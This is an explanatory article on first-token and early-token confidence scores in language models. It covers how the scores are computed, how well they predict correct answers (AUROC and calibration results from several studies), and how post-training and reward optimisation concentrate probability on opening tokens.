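# Early-token confidence in language models: when it signals a correct answer and when it misleads

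## What is early-token confidence, and what would make it a signal of correctness?

Early-token confidence is a family of scores for judging the answers of large language models. A language model writes one small piece of text, called a token, at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An early-token score uses only the probabilities at the start of a response, or at the start of the answer inside it. The score is high when nearly all the probability is on one opening and low when it is spread over many.

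Early-token confidence is attractive because it takes little compute. A common way to find unreliable answers is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, compared an early-token score with a method of this kind, which needs ten extra answers per question and a second model to decide which answers mean the same thing. The early-token score needs only one answer, so generation takes about an eleventh of the compute. A system could use the score to decide when to decline a question, look something up or pass the answer to a person for checking. These uses assume that confident starts go with correct answers, but nothing in the way language models work guarantees this.

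Researchers can compute these scores only when they can see the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters. These models have up to about 72 billion parameters, and the findings may not carry over to larger or proprietary ones.

### How a model arrives at its first token

A token is a piece of text, often a whole word with the space before it, though rarer words are split into several tokens. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Trivial differences in form can change the token. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence is one token, but "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". The same answer may therefore have several possible first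 tokens, which causes problems for any score computed from individual tokens.

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which together form the next-token distribution. It raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their sum. The 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook has an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

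A decoding method then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Most chat systems sample, using a setting called temperature that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even split. The order of the four words stays the same, so greedy decoding would pick "all" at each of these temperatures. Temperature alone can thus raise a confidence score to 0.95, so a score means little unless its temperature is known. Gabriel and Wang apply softmax to the unscaled logits, which amounts to a temperature of 1.

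What the probabilities mean depends on how the model was trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and a model with only this training is a base model. Developers then usually train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and after that on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. This last step often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the preferred kind of output. Post-training is all training after pretraining, and an instruction-tuned model is one released after post-training.

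Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each token comes next in the training text. A base model's 0.44 is therefore an estimate of how often the token comes next in text, not of how likely it is to be true. Instruction tuning keeps the same penalty but applies it to a much narrower body of text, and preference training optimises for what people prefer, so an instruction-tuned model's probabilities can't be interpreted as simply.

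### Why the first token conditions everything after it

The probability of a whole sequence follows from the next-token distributions by the chain rule, which Jurafsky and Martin write as

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, group all the tokens after the first into one continuation:

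P(response | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, first token).

The first token's probability is a factor in this product, so a complete answer can't be more probable than its first token. The distribution for every later token is also conditioned on the first token, and ordinary decoding never revises that first choice.

Jurafsky and Martin's example of a short factual question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The first token of the answer should be "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" should be the most probable continuation. If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.9 and then "Darwin" 0.95, the full name has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the model instead split its probability for the next token between "Darwin" and "Dickens", the first-token score would still be 0.9, because the uncertainty appears only at the second token.

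The chain rule shows that the first token matters, but not whether its probability tells us much about the rest of the output. In *How Confident Is the First Token?*, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) assume that a concentrated first-token distribution is an early proxy for the model's confidence in its whole output, which they call the First-Token Confidence Hypothesis. Their reason is that uncertainty at the start often grows as generation goes on. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that does not follow from the chain rule. Even if the hypothesis holds, it connects the first token only to the model's overall confidence, and whether that confidence tracks correctness is a separate question.

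For early-token confidence to signal correctness, the token has to carry some of the answer and its probability has to depend on the question. Chen and colleagues describe how the second condition can fail. In classification tasks, where the model must choose from a fixed set of labels, a label that was very common in the training text can get a high probability whatever the input. The distribution then looks as concentrated as it would if the model had used the input well.

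### Three things called "the first token"

Whether the first token contains any of the answer depends on the kind of response it begins, and the research literature uses "first token" for three different things. For the question about *The Origin of Species*, the first token may be "C" if the model is given four lettered options. It will probably be "Charles" if the model is told to be brief. With no instruction, it may well be "The", the start of a full sentence.

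The option letter has the longest history. Standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, score a model by comparing the probabilities of the letters at the first position of its answer. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), this made sense for base models because they followed instructions so poorly that their free text was often uninterpretable, and ranking the options by probability avoided the need to read it. Instruction-tuned models write readable answers, but these can disagree with the letter probabilities, so the score may be for an answer the model never gives. The same paper shows an example from Llama2-7b-Chat, an early open-weight chat model. *My Answer is C* (2024) found heavy mismatch across the instruction-tuned models it examined, and singled out sensitive questions, which a model is likely to refuse, as a case where the letter probabilities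 are especially doubtful.

In a short factual answer, the token of interest is the answer token, the first one that carries content. To find it, Gabriel and Wang instruct the model to answer in as few words as possible, then skip whitespace, punctuation and stock prefixes such as "Answer:". This token usually begins a name or an entity. It is often only a fragment of the answer, and the same answer can begin with other tokens. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give the example of St. Basil's Cathedral, whose accepted names can begin with "Saint", "St" or "C". They add up the probabilities of all such beginnings, a sum that may be called concept mass. Computing it requires a list of the correct answers, so it is useful for research but can't be used to warn a user.

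A longer response typically starts with an opener, such as "First", "Let" or "To". Kim and No, who study mathematical reasoning, also skip whitespace and control markers before picking out the first token, but that token still contains none of the solution. In their experiments, the opener's probability is only weakly related to whether the solution is correct. The model emits the first token of its answer later, at a position Yeom and colleagues call the commitment step. In short answers from instruction-tuned models, the commitment step is the first position. It comes later when the answer is part of a full sentence, and after a page of reasoning it can be hundreds of tokens into the response.

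Confusing these objects can distort measured accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and graded each response by its first character. With ordinary prompts, the models averaged between 70 and 90 per cent correct. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, all five scored between 10 and 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the grader marked opening words like "The" and "Let" as wrong options. When Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the same reasoning, appended "Final answer:" and had the model choose one letter, accuracy recovered fully.

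Evidence about one of these objects is therefore weak evidence about the others. First-token confidence may well predict correctness when the first token is "Charles" but not when it is "Let".

### From a distribution to a score

The simplest score is the probability of the top token, which is 0.44 for "all" in the example above. With multiple-choice letters, some of the probability may fall on tokens that are not letters. Suppose "C" gets 0.30, the other three letters share 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 falls on words such as "The". The raw probability, 0.30, is how likely the response is to begin with "C". Dividing it by the total for the four letters gives 0.75, the probability of "C" if the response must be one of those letters. Both numbers are called first-token confidence.

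Gabriel and Wang use the shape of the distribution instead. They keep the K most probable tokens at the position of the answer token, with K = 100, and rescale their probabilities so that they sum to 1. From the rescaled probabilities p₁ … p_K they compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, and turn it into a score between 0 and 1:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

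Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it is highest, at log K, when all K tokens are equally likely. "Normalised" here means divided by log K. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that is higher when the probability is more concentrated.

If one token has probability 0.9 and a single rival has 0.1, the entropy is 0.325. Dividing that by 4.605, the natural logarithm of 100, gives 0.071, so the score is 1 − 0.071, or about 0.93. If two tokens have 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.693 and the score is still about 0.85. Ten equally likely tokens would score 0.5. The score also depends on K, and with K = 1,000 the even split would score 0.90. Gabriel and Wang fixed K at 100 and did not try other values. The score still puts the 0.9/0.1 case above the even split, which is all that ranking requires, but a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85 per cent chance of being right.

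The entropy score can also change while the top-token probability stays the same. When the top token has probability 0.5, the entropy score is 0.85 if one other token holds the remaining half, but 0.42 if fifty others hold 0.01 each. It isn't obvious which behaviour is preferable, because the fifty tokens may be fifty different guesses, or partly different spellings of the same few, and neither score distinguishes these cases.

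### Ranking answers and stating odds

A score can be useful in two ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring or halving every score doesn't change it.

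A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Karmakar and Chatterjee use a common version, which sorts answers by confidence into ten bins of equal width, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in the bin.

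Suppose five of ten answers are right, each with a score of 0.99, and five are wrong, each with a score of 0.92. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. But all ten fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.955 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.455, which is very poor. A cut-off at 0.95 would catch every error, but someone who trusted any answer scoring above 0.9, expecting it to be right at least 90% of the time, would accept all five wrong answers.

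Conversely, a score can be calibrated but useless for finding errors. If all ten answers get a score of 0.5, the ECE is 0 because half of them are right, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

Measured calibration also depends on choices unrelated to the model, such as whether the label probability is rescaled. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE with both the raw and the rescaled probability across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. The gap was largest for Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentence-sentiment task, where the raw probability gave a very poor ECE of 0.891 and the rescaled one a fairly good 0.066.

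Whether an early-token score ranks right answers above wrong ones is therefore a separate question from whether its value can be read literally as the chance that the answer is right.

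## How well does first-token confidence predict whether a short answer is right?

Gabriel and Wang tested their entropy score on short factual answers from three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model answered the same 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and the same 1,000 questions from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The models could not consult any documents. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and marked it right or wrong.

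Averaged over the six pairings of model and dataset, the first-token score had an AUROC of 0.820, meaning it ranked a right answer above a wrong one about four times in five. The next best method, at 0.793, was semantic agreement, which samples ten more answers and counts how many mean the same as the original. Verbalised confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct, averaged 0.700.

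| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | First-token AUROC | Semantic agreement AUROC | Verbalised AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |

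The choice of dataset affected scores more than the choice between the two best methods, first-token confidence and semantic agreement. First-token confidence averaged 0.875 on PopQA and 0.764 on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.111, while its average lead over semantic agreement was only 0.027.

A lead that small could be luck, so Gabriel and Wang redrew the 1,000 questions at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and counted how often the lead disappeared. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the first-token score beat semantic agreement in three of the six pairings: Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA. Testing six pairings makes a lucky result more likely, and under a strict correction for this the TriviaQA result (p = 0.014) would no longer be significant. Gabriel and Wang claim only that their score matches semantic agreement, which seems right. A match is enough to make the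 first-token score attractive because it needs less compute.

### Why one distribution can stand in for ten answers

Semantic agreement must count "Darwin" and "Charles Darwin" as the same answer. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, therefore groups two answers together if each implies the other. The score is the share of the ten sampled answers in the same group as the greedy answer, so seven matches give 0.7.

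Suppose a model, asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, gives "Charles" a probability of 0.6 and "Alfred" 0.4, and each leads to only one full name. The first-token distribution then gives the exact probability of "Charles Darwin" without any sampling. The share of sampled answers that are "Charles Darwin" is only a rough estimate of that probability. At the sampling temperature that Gabriel and Wang used, 0.7, "Charles" would come up 64 per cent of the time, and its share in ten samples would typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

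One of Gabriel and Wang's simpler baselines comes close to testing this explanation. It compares only the first word of each of ten randomly sampled answers with the first word of the greedy answer, so it uses nearly the same position as the first-token score but relies on samples. It averaged 0.752 and did worse than the first-token score in all six pairings.

Sampling can still help when answers start the same but diverge later, like "Charles Darwin" and "Charles Dickens", or start differently but mean the same thing. If such cases were common, combining the two scores should work much better than using either alone. Gabriel and Wang combined them with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each score, and the AUROC rose by 0.021 on average over the first-token score alone. They consider this gain small, though it is nearly as large as the first-token score's lead over semantic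 agreement. The largest gain, 0.045, was for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the two scores were also least correlated (0.54, against an average of 0.67). They think sampling adds more there because TriviaQA answers are longer and vary more in wording.

Longer texts also provide some evidence that uncertainty is concentrated at the start of a wrong claim. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked each hallucinated span, or stretch of text that contradicts the source material or has no basis in it. They recomputed the token probabilities for Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, then measured how well entropy separated hallucinated tokens from the rest. The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a span but only slightly above 0.5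 for later tokens, and the median span was six to eight tokens long. A plausible explanation is that once a response contains "Alfred Russel", "Wallace" is easy to predict whether or not the claim is true. Averaging confidence over every token of a wrong answer would therefore probably weaken the signal.

But the 0.8 figure may overstate how well the method works. The comparison group was non-hallucinated tokens in general, including word endings and function words that any model predicts easily. The first token of a correct name might look uncertain compared with those too. Snel and Oh also found that detectability varied widely between responses. In real use, a detector would have no annotations showing where a span begins. A short factual answer avoids this problem because it usually makes one claim, which starts at the answer token.

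### Length, and what the test leaves out

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, so a confidence score could predict correctness merely by tracking length. Gabriel and Wang found weak negative correlations between first-token confidence and answer length, from −0.11 to −0.25. When they controlled for correctness, the correlation on PopQA fell to nearly zero (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA it stayed at about −0.18 for Llama and Mistral, so correctness does not fully explain the correlation there.

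The study covers short answers in English from three open-weight models. Gabriel and Wang did not compare their score with some other methods that take little compute, such as the probability of the whole answer, or the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. Their judge model belongs to the same family as one of the models it marked, which may have favoured that model, and no human annotators checked its marks. They also warn that the score can't be expected to catch confident errors, since a wrong answer can have the same concentrated first-token distribution as a right one.

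### Multiple-choice questions

An older study, *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), tested far more models. It ran 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with nearly 600,000 prompts in all. The models included several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 and two proprietary OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. All of them are now several generations old, so their individual scores matter less than the comparison between them.

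Plaut and colleagues prompted models to answer with only the letter of an option, then searched each response for that letter and used its probability as the confidence score. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their probabilities implied. Still, right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. The average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, barely better than chance, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo.

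More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. Calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy. Its correlation was −0.21, which could easily be chance with so few models. Plaut and colleagues concluded that discrimination should keep improving as models become more capable, while calibration should not, at least under the training methods of the time. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in discrimination. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.599 and 0.757.

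Plaut and colleagues also tested whether a miscalibrated score could help a model decide when to decline a question. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost either one point or two. They chose 20 questions at random, found the confidence cut-off that gave each model its best score on them, and applied it to the remaining questions. Using half of all the questions to choose the cut-off worked only slightly better than using 20, but using 10 worked much worse.

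With a two-point penalty for wrong answers, withholding low-confidence answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. With a one-point penalty, the strongest models gained almost nothing (GPT-4 Turbo went from 73.3 to 73.6), because many of the answers that a usually correct model withholds would have been right. The largest improvements are the least impressive. Falcon 7B, for example, rose from −112.9 to −2.7 under the two-point penalty, but it would have scored 0 by declining every question.

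The experiment shows that an uncalibrated score can still be useful if someone has a few marked questions of the right kind for setting the cut-off. It doesn't show that a cut-off chosen on one kind of question would work on another, and Gabriel and Wang advise setting a separate cut-off for each domain.

### Why lower accuracy can come with a higher AUROC

Plaut and colleagues found higher AUROCs in more accurate models, but Gabriel and Wang got their best AUROCs on PopQA, where the models were right only about a quarter of the time. The difference between multiple-choice and written answers may explain much of this apparent conflict, because a guess among four options is often right.

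Suppose an idealised model answers half of the questions correctly with high confidence and guesses at random with low confidence on the other half. If it has to write its answers, a guess is almost never right, so almost every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and the AUROC is close to 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right but have the same low confidence as the wrong ones, so the AUROC falls to 0.90. With two options, it falls to 0.83.

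Now suppose the model guesses at random on 90 per cent of the questions. Its AUROC is only 0.65 with four options, but still 1 with written answers. Low accuracy therefore reduces discrimination in multiple choice, but need not when the model writes its own answer.

Falcon 7B got 29 per cent of its multiple-choice questions right, close to what guessing would achieve, and no confidence score can pick out right answers that are mostly luck. Lucky guesses may also help explain why the average AUROC across the 14 models was lowest, at 0.579, on WinoGrande, a dataset of ambiguous sentences with only two options each. Accuracy there was 59 per cent, about average for the five datasets. Plaut and colleagues suspect that the AUROC was low because WinoGrande's questions are designed to mislead. Both explanations may be right, but GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.777 on WinoGrande.

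### Weaker results from newer and larger models

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Another model made each question multiple choice by writing three wrong options, one of them similar to the right answer. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the confidence score was the probability of the option number that came next, adjusted for overconfidence using a correction fitted on separate questions.

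On the 1,000 test questions, the AUROC was only about 0.62 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. It was 0.68 for DeepSeek 671B, 0.70 for Qwen 80B and 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues also report much higher values from the calibration step, 0.81 for Gemma and 0.90 for GPT-4o, and do not explain the gap. The lower values are safer to use because they come from the same questions as the main experiment.

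Lucky guesses alone can't explain Gemma's low AUROC. Gemma answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy the idealised model above would still have an AUROC of 0.86. Gemma must often have given a wrong option as much probability as it gave to right answers on other questions. The similar wrong options probably contributed, since a model may identify the right general area and still choose the wrong name.

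Gemma's internal activations may also have contained information about correctness that its output probability did not capture. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be right. Its best AUROC was 0.59, no better than that of the output probability. A more complex classifier might find more, but this result gives little reason to think that a better formula for the score would have made it a good predictor.

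Kumaran and colleagues mainly studied whether confidence affects what a model does, and they found that it does. When GPT-4o could decline to answer, it declined 56.6 per cent of the questions, mostly those on which its earlier confidence had been lower. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1 per cent, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything, which is a small gain for declining more than half of the questions. They also added patterns of activity associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activations. Abstention fell from 66.5 per cent at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0 per cent at the strongest high-confidence setting, and accuracy on the answered questions fell from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent. Confidence can therefore strongly influence whether a model answers, even when it is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

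These results complicate the forecast that discrimination will improve with capability. GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.75 on SimpleQA is below the 0.855 that the older GPT-4 Turbo averaged on Plaut and colleagues' datasets. The trend came from comparing models on the same questions, so a gap between different sets of questions doesn't refute it. But the gap does mean that a high AUROC on ordinary benchmarks is a poor guide to how well the score will separate right answers from wrong ones on harder questions.

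Asking the models for their confidence worked even less well. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, verbalised confidence had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, lower than those for token probability in all four models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark with ten options per question, small models' stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities for the same answers. The model may also fail to write a usable number. With one wording of the task, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable number in only 0.2 per cent of its responses on a sentiment dataset.

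### How the definition, the prompt and the marking change the figure

Using the raw probability of the chosen letter instead of the rescaled one can change the results for the same multiple-choice answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the two and found that the effect on calibration error depended on the prompt. The average difference was largest, at 0.247, when the prompt included three worked examples, and was 0.085 when only the order of the instructions changed.

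Rescaling can also change AUROC, which Karmakar and Chatterjee did not measure, because the total probability of the answer letters differs between questions. Suppose the chosen letter has a probability of 0.30 out of a total of 0.40 on one question, and 0.50 out of 0.95 on another. The second answer ranks higher by raw probability, but rescaling gives the first 0.75 and the second about 0.53, which reverses the order. If only one of the two answers is right, only one of these definitions of confidence ranks it higher.

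The prompt can also change which questions a model answers correctly. Across four prompts for the same sentiment task, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy varied by 50 percentage points and Qwen-2.5-7B's by about 10. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten instruction-tuned models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and found that size did not reliably predict which would be more stable. Plaut and colleagues tried two phrasings and found no significant difference in AUROC, but both asked for a single letter in much the same way. Gabriel and Wang used one answering prompt throughout, so it is unclear how much their 0.820 depends on it.

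Grading errors usually pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and the true AUROC is 0.82, but the grader marks one in ten right answers as wrong, regardless of the model's confidence. Six right answers are then grouped with the 40 wrong ones, and because their confidence is typical of right answers, the measured AUROC drops to 0.78. This 0.04 drop is larger than the first-token score's average lead over semantic agreement. Comparisons between methods are more robust than the individual AUROC figures, because every method is scored against the same grades.

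## How does post-training concentrate probability on the first tokens?

Nearly all the models in these tests had gone through post-training, which narrows a model's choice of tokens, especially at the start of a response. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. If H is the entropy of the whole response and N is its length in tokens, then

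branching factor = exp(H / N).

A model that chose evenly among k tokens at every step would have a branching factor of k. If every step had the earlier 0.9/0.1 split, which has an entropy of 0.325, the branching factor would be e^0.325, or about 1.38.

Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered MMLU questions, wrote stories and news articles, wrote text that avoided banned words, and continued strings of random tokens. The researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, keeping at each step only the most probable tokens that together held 90 per cent of the probability. This cut-off hides some uncertainty, because a token with a probability of 0.92 counts as the only option.

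The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the instruction-tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of the response, where post-training could reduce the branching factor tenfold, from about 12 to about 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 gives about 250,000 equally likely openings, while 1.2 gives two or three.

These figures do not isolate the first token, because Yang and colleagues computed the branching factor over blocks of five tokens and smoothed the resulting curves. Averaging can also obscure where the uncertainty is. In their example of two-token responses, one model chooses evenly between two tokens at each step, while another chooses evenly among four tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2, but the second model would have a lower first-token confidence score.

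Base models also become more predictable as a response gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. Yang and colleagues replaced the earlier part of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally fell again in both base and instruction-tuned models. The gradual decline therefore seems to come from a model conditioning on its own text. Post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early decline steeper.

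The size of the gap also depends on the temperature. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.28 for the instruction-tuned version, and both answered about 78 per cent correctly. At a temperature of 1 without the 90 per cent cut-off, the base model's accuracy fell to 63.5 per cent, but the instruction-tuned model's fell only to 75.9 per cent. The lower temperature and the cut-off had apparently given the base model much of the concentration that the instruction-tuned model already had.

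A few early words may produce much of this concentration. Yang and colleagues had the base Llama 3 70B model write responses, with a small instruction-tuned model supplying one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU. Yang and colleagues suggest that base models can already continue text in predictable ways, and that post-training mostly steers them toward these continuations through stock openings such as "Sure".

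### Which stage of training is responsible

Much of the concentration appears before preference training. In one openly released series of models, Yang and colleagues found that instruction tuning cut the branching factor on story writing from 4.05 to 2.35. Preference training then cut it only to 2.17, whether by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Instruction tuning does not always have the larger effect. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it reduced the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent, but in the 13-billion-parameter version, instruction tuning reduced it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent.

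Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version usually changes the prompt as well as the parameters. Yang and colleagues used the official chat format for the instruction-tuned models, and that format could itself favour certain openings. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the parameters. They subtracted a base model's parameters from those of its tuned version to get the update from tuning, then added that update, multiplied by α, to the base model. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the released tuned model, and α = 1.25 exaggerates the update.

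The prompts asked for random draws, such as a fair coin flip, a number from 1 to 5 with equal probabilities, or one of two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The answers are very short, so the first token mostly determines which one the model gives. Jang and colleagues recorded the probability of the most likely permitted answer and averaged it over five tasks.

| α | OLMo 2 7B, base to instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B, base to full post-training |
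|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.395 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.404 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.456 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.477 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.550 | 0.947 |

The probability rose at every step in both models. For Qwen, more than half of the rise between the base and released models came in the last quarter of the update. The released models reached 0.477 and 0.849. The end points in the paper's main text, 0.55 and 0.95, are from the exaggerated update. The OLMo update contains only instruction tuning, unlike the Qwen update, so comparing the two columns can't show which developer's methods concentrate probability more.

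A model that followed the five instructions perfectly would average 0.46. Qwen's base model was already above that, and tuning moved it much further away. OLMo's tuned model averaged close to 0.46, but its answers matched the requested distributions less well than the base model's did. Jang and colleagues measured the mismatch as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Tuning raised this distance from 0.236 to 0.317 for OLMo and from 0.198 to 0.459 for Qwen. OLMo's tuned model must therefore have been too concentrated on some tasks and too spread out on others, or have favoured the wrong answers.

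The released Qwen model had a distance of 0.540 with its usual chat format, so the format probably adds to the effect, but the change in parameters accounts for most of it. More training does not always cause concentration. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base model on trillions of additional non-instruction tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 in the same test.

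These tasks have no correct answer, so concentration can't reflect better knowledge of it. When asked 200 times to flip a coin, GPT-4o answered "heads" 85 per cent of the time. At least some of the confidence in a post-trained model's first token must therefore be unrelated to correctness. The experiment doesn't show how much is unrelated on factual questions, where it may be right to give one answer most of the probability.

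### What a reward for correct answers should do

Training on rewards could, in principle, put information about correctness into the first token. Suppose a response y earns a reward R(y) of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so training aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

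where π₀ is the starting model's distribution over responses and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π is a standard result:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The reason is that the objective can be rewritten as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

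With a reward of 0 or 1, every wrong response keeps its old weight and every right response has its weight multiplied by e^(1/β). The new weight of a first token f is the sum over all the responses that begin with it. Let s(f) be its success rate, the chance that a response from the starting model is right if it begins with f. A share s(f) of the old probability is then multiplied by e^(1/β), while the remaining 1 − s(f) is unchanged, which gives

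π*(f) = π₀(f) × [s(f) × e^(1/β) + 1 − s(f)] / Z
= π₀(f) × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) × s(f)] / Z.

A first token therefore gains probability if its continuations succeed more often than those of other first tokens. For example, suppose two first tokens start out equally likely, their success rates are 0.8 and 0.4, and β is 0.5. Then e^(1/β) is about 7.39, and the factors in brackets are 1 + 6.39 × 0.8 ≈ 6.11 and 1 + 6.39 × 0.4 ≈ 3.56. Dividing each factor by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.63 and 0.37.

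A weaker penalty moves the probabilities further, up to a limit. As β approaches 0, the 1 in the brackets becomes negligible and the ratio approaches 0.8 to 0.4, or 2:1. The less successful opening keeps a third of the probability because some of its continuations are right, and training can favour those continuations without eliminating the opening.

Most of the improvement in this example comes from changes after the first token. The starting model is correct 60 per cent of the time. Changing only the probabilities of the openings would raise that to 65 per cent, but the full optimum reaches 92 per cent because correct continuations also become more likely within each opening.

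The effect is much stronger when the first token largely decides the answer. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Charles" with probability 0.2 and "Alfred" with probability 0.8, and only "Charles" leads to the right name. With β = 0.5, the probability of "Charles" rises to 0.65, making it the more likely opening. The optimum has no limit like 2:1 here, because "Alfred" never leads to the right name and loses all its probability as β approaches 0.

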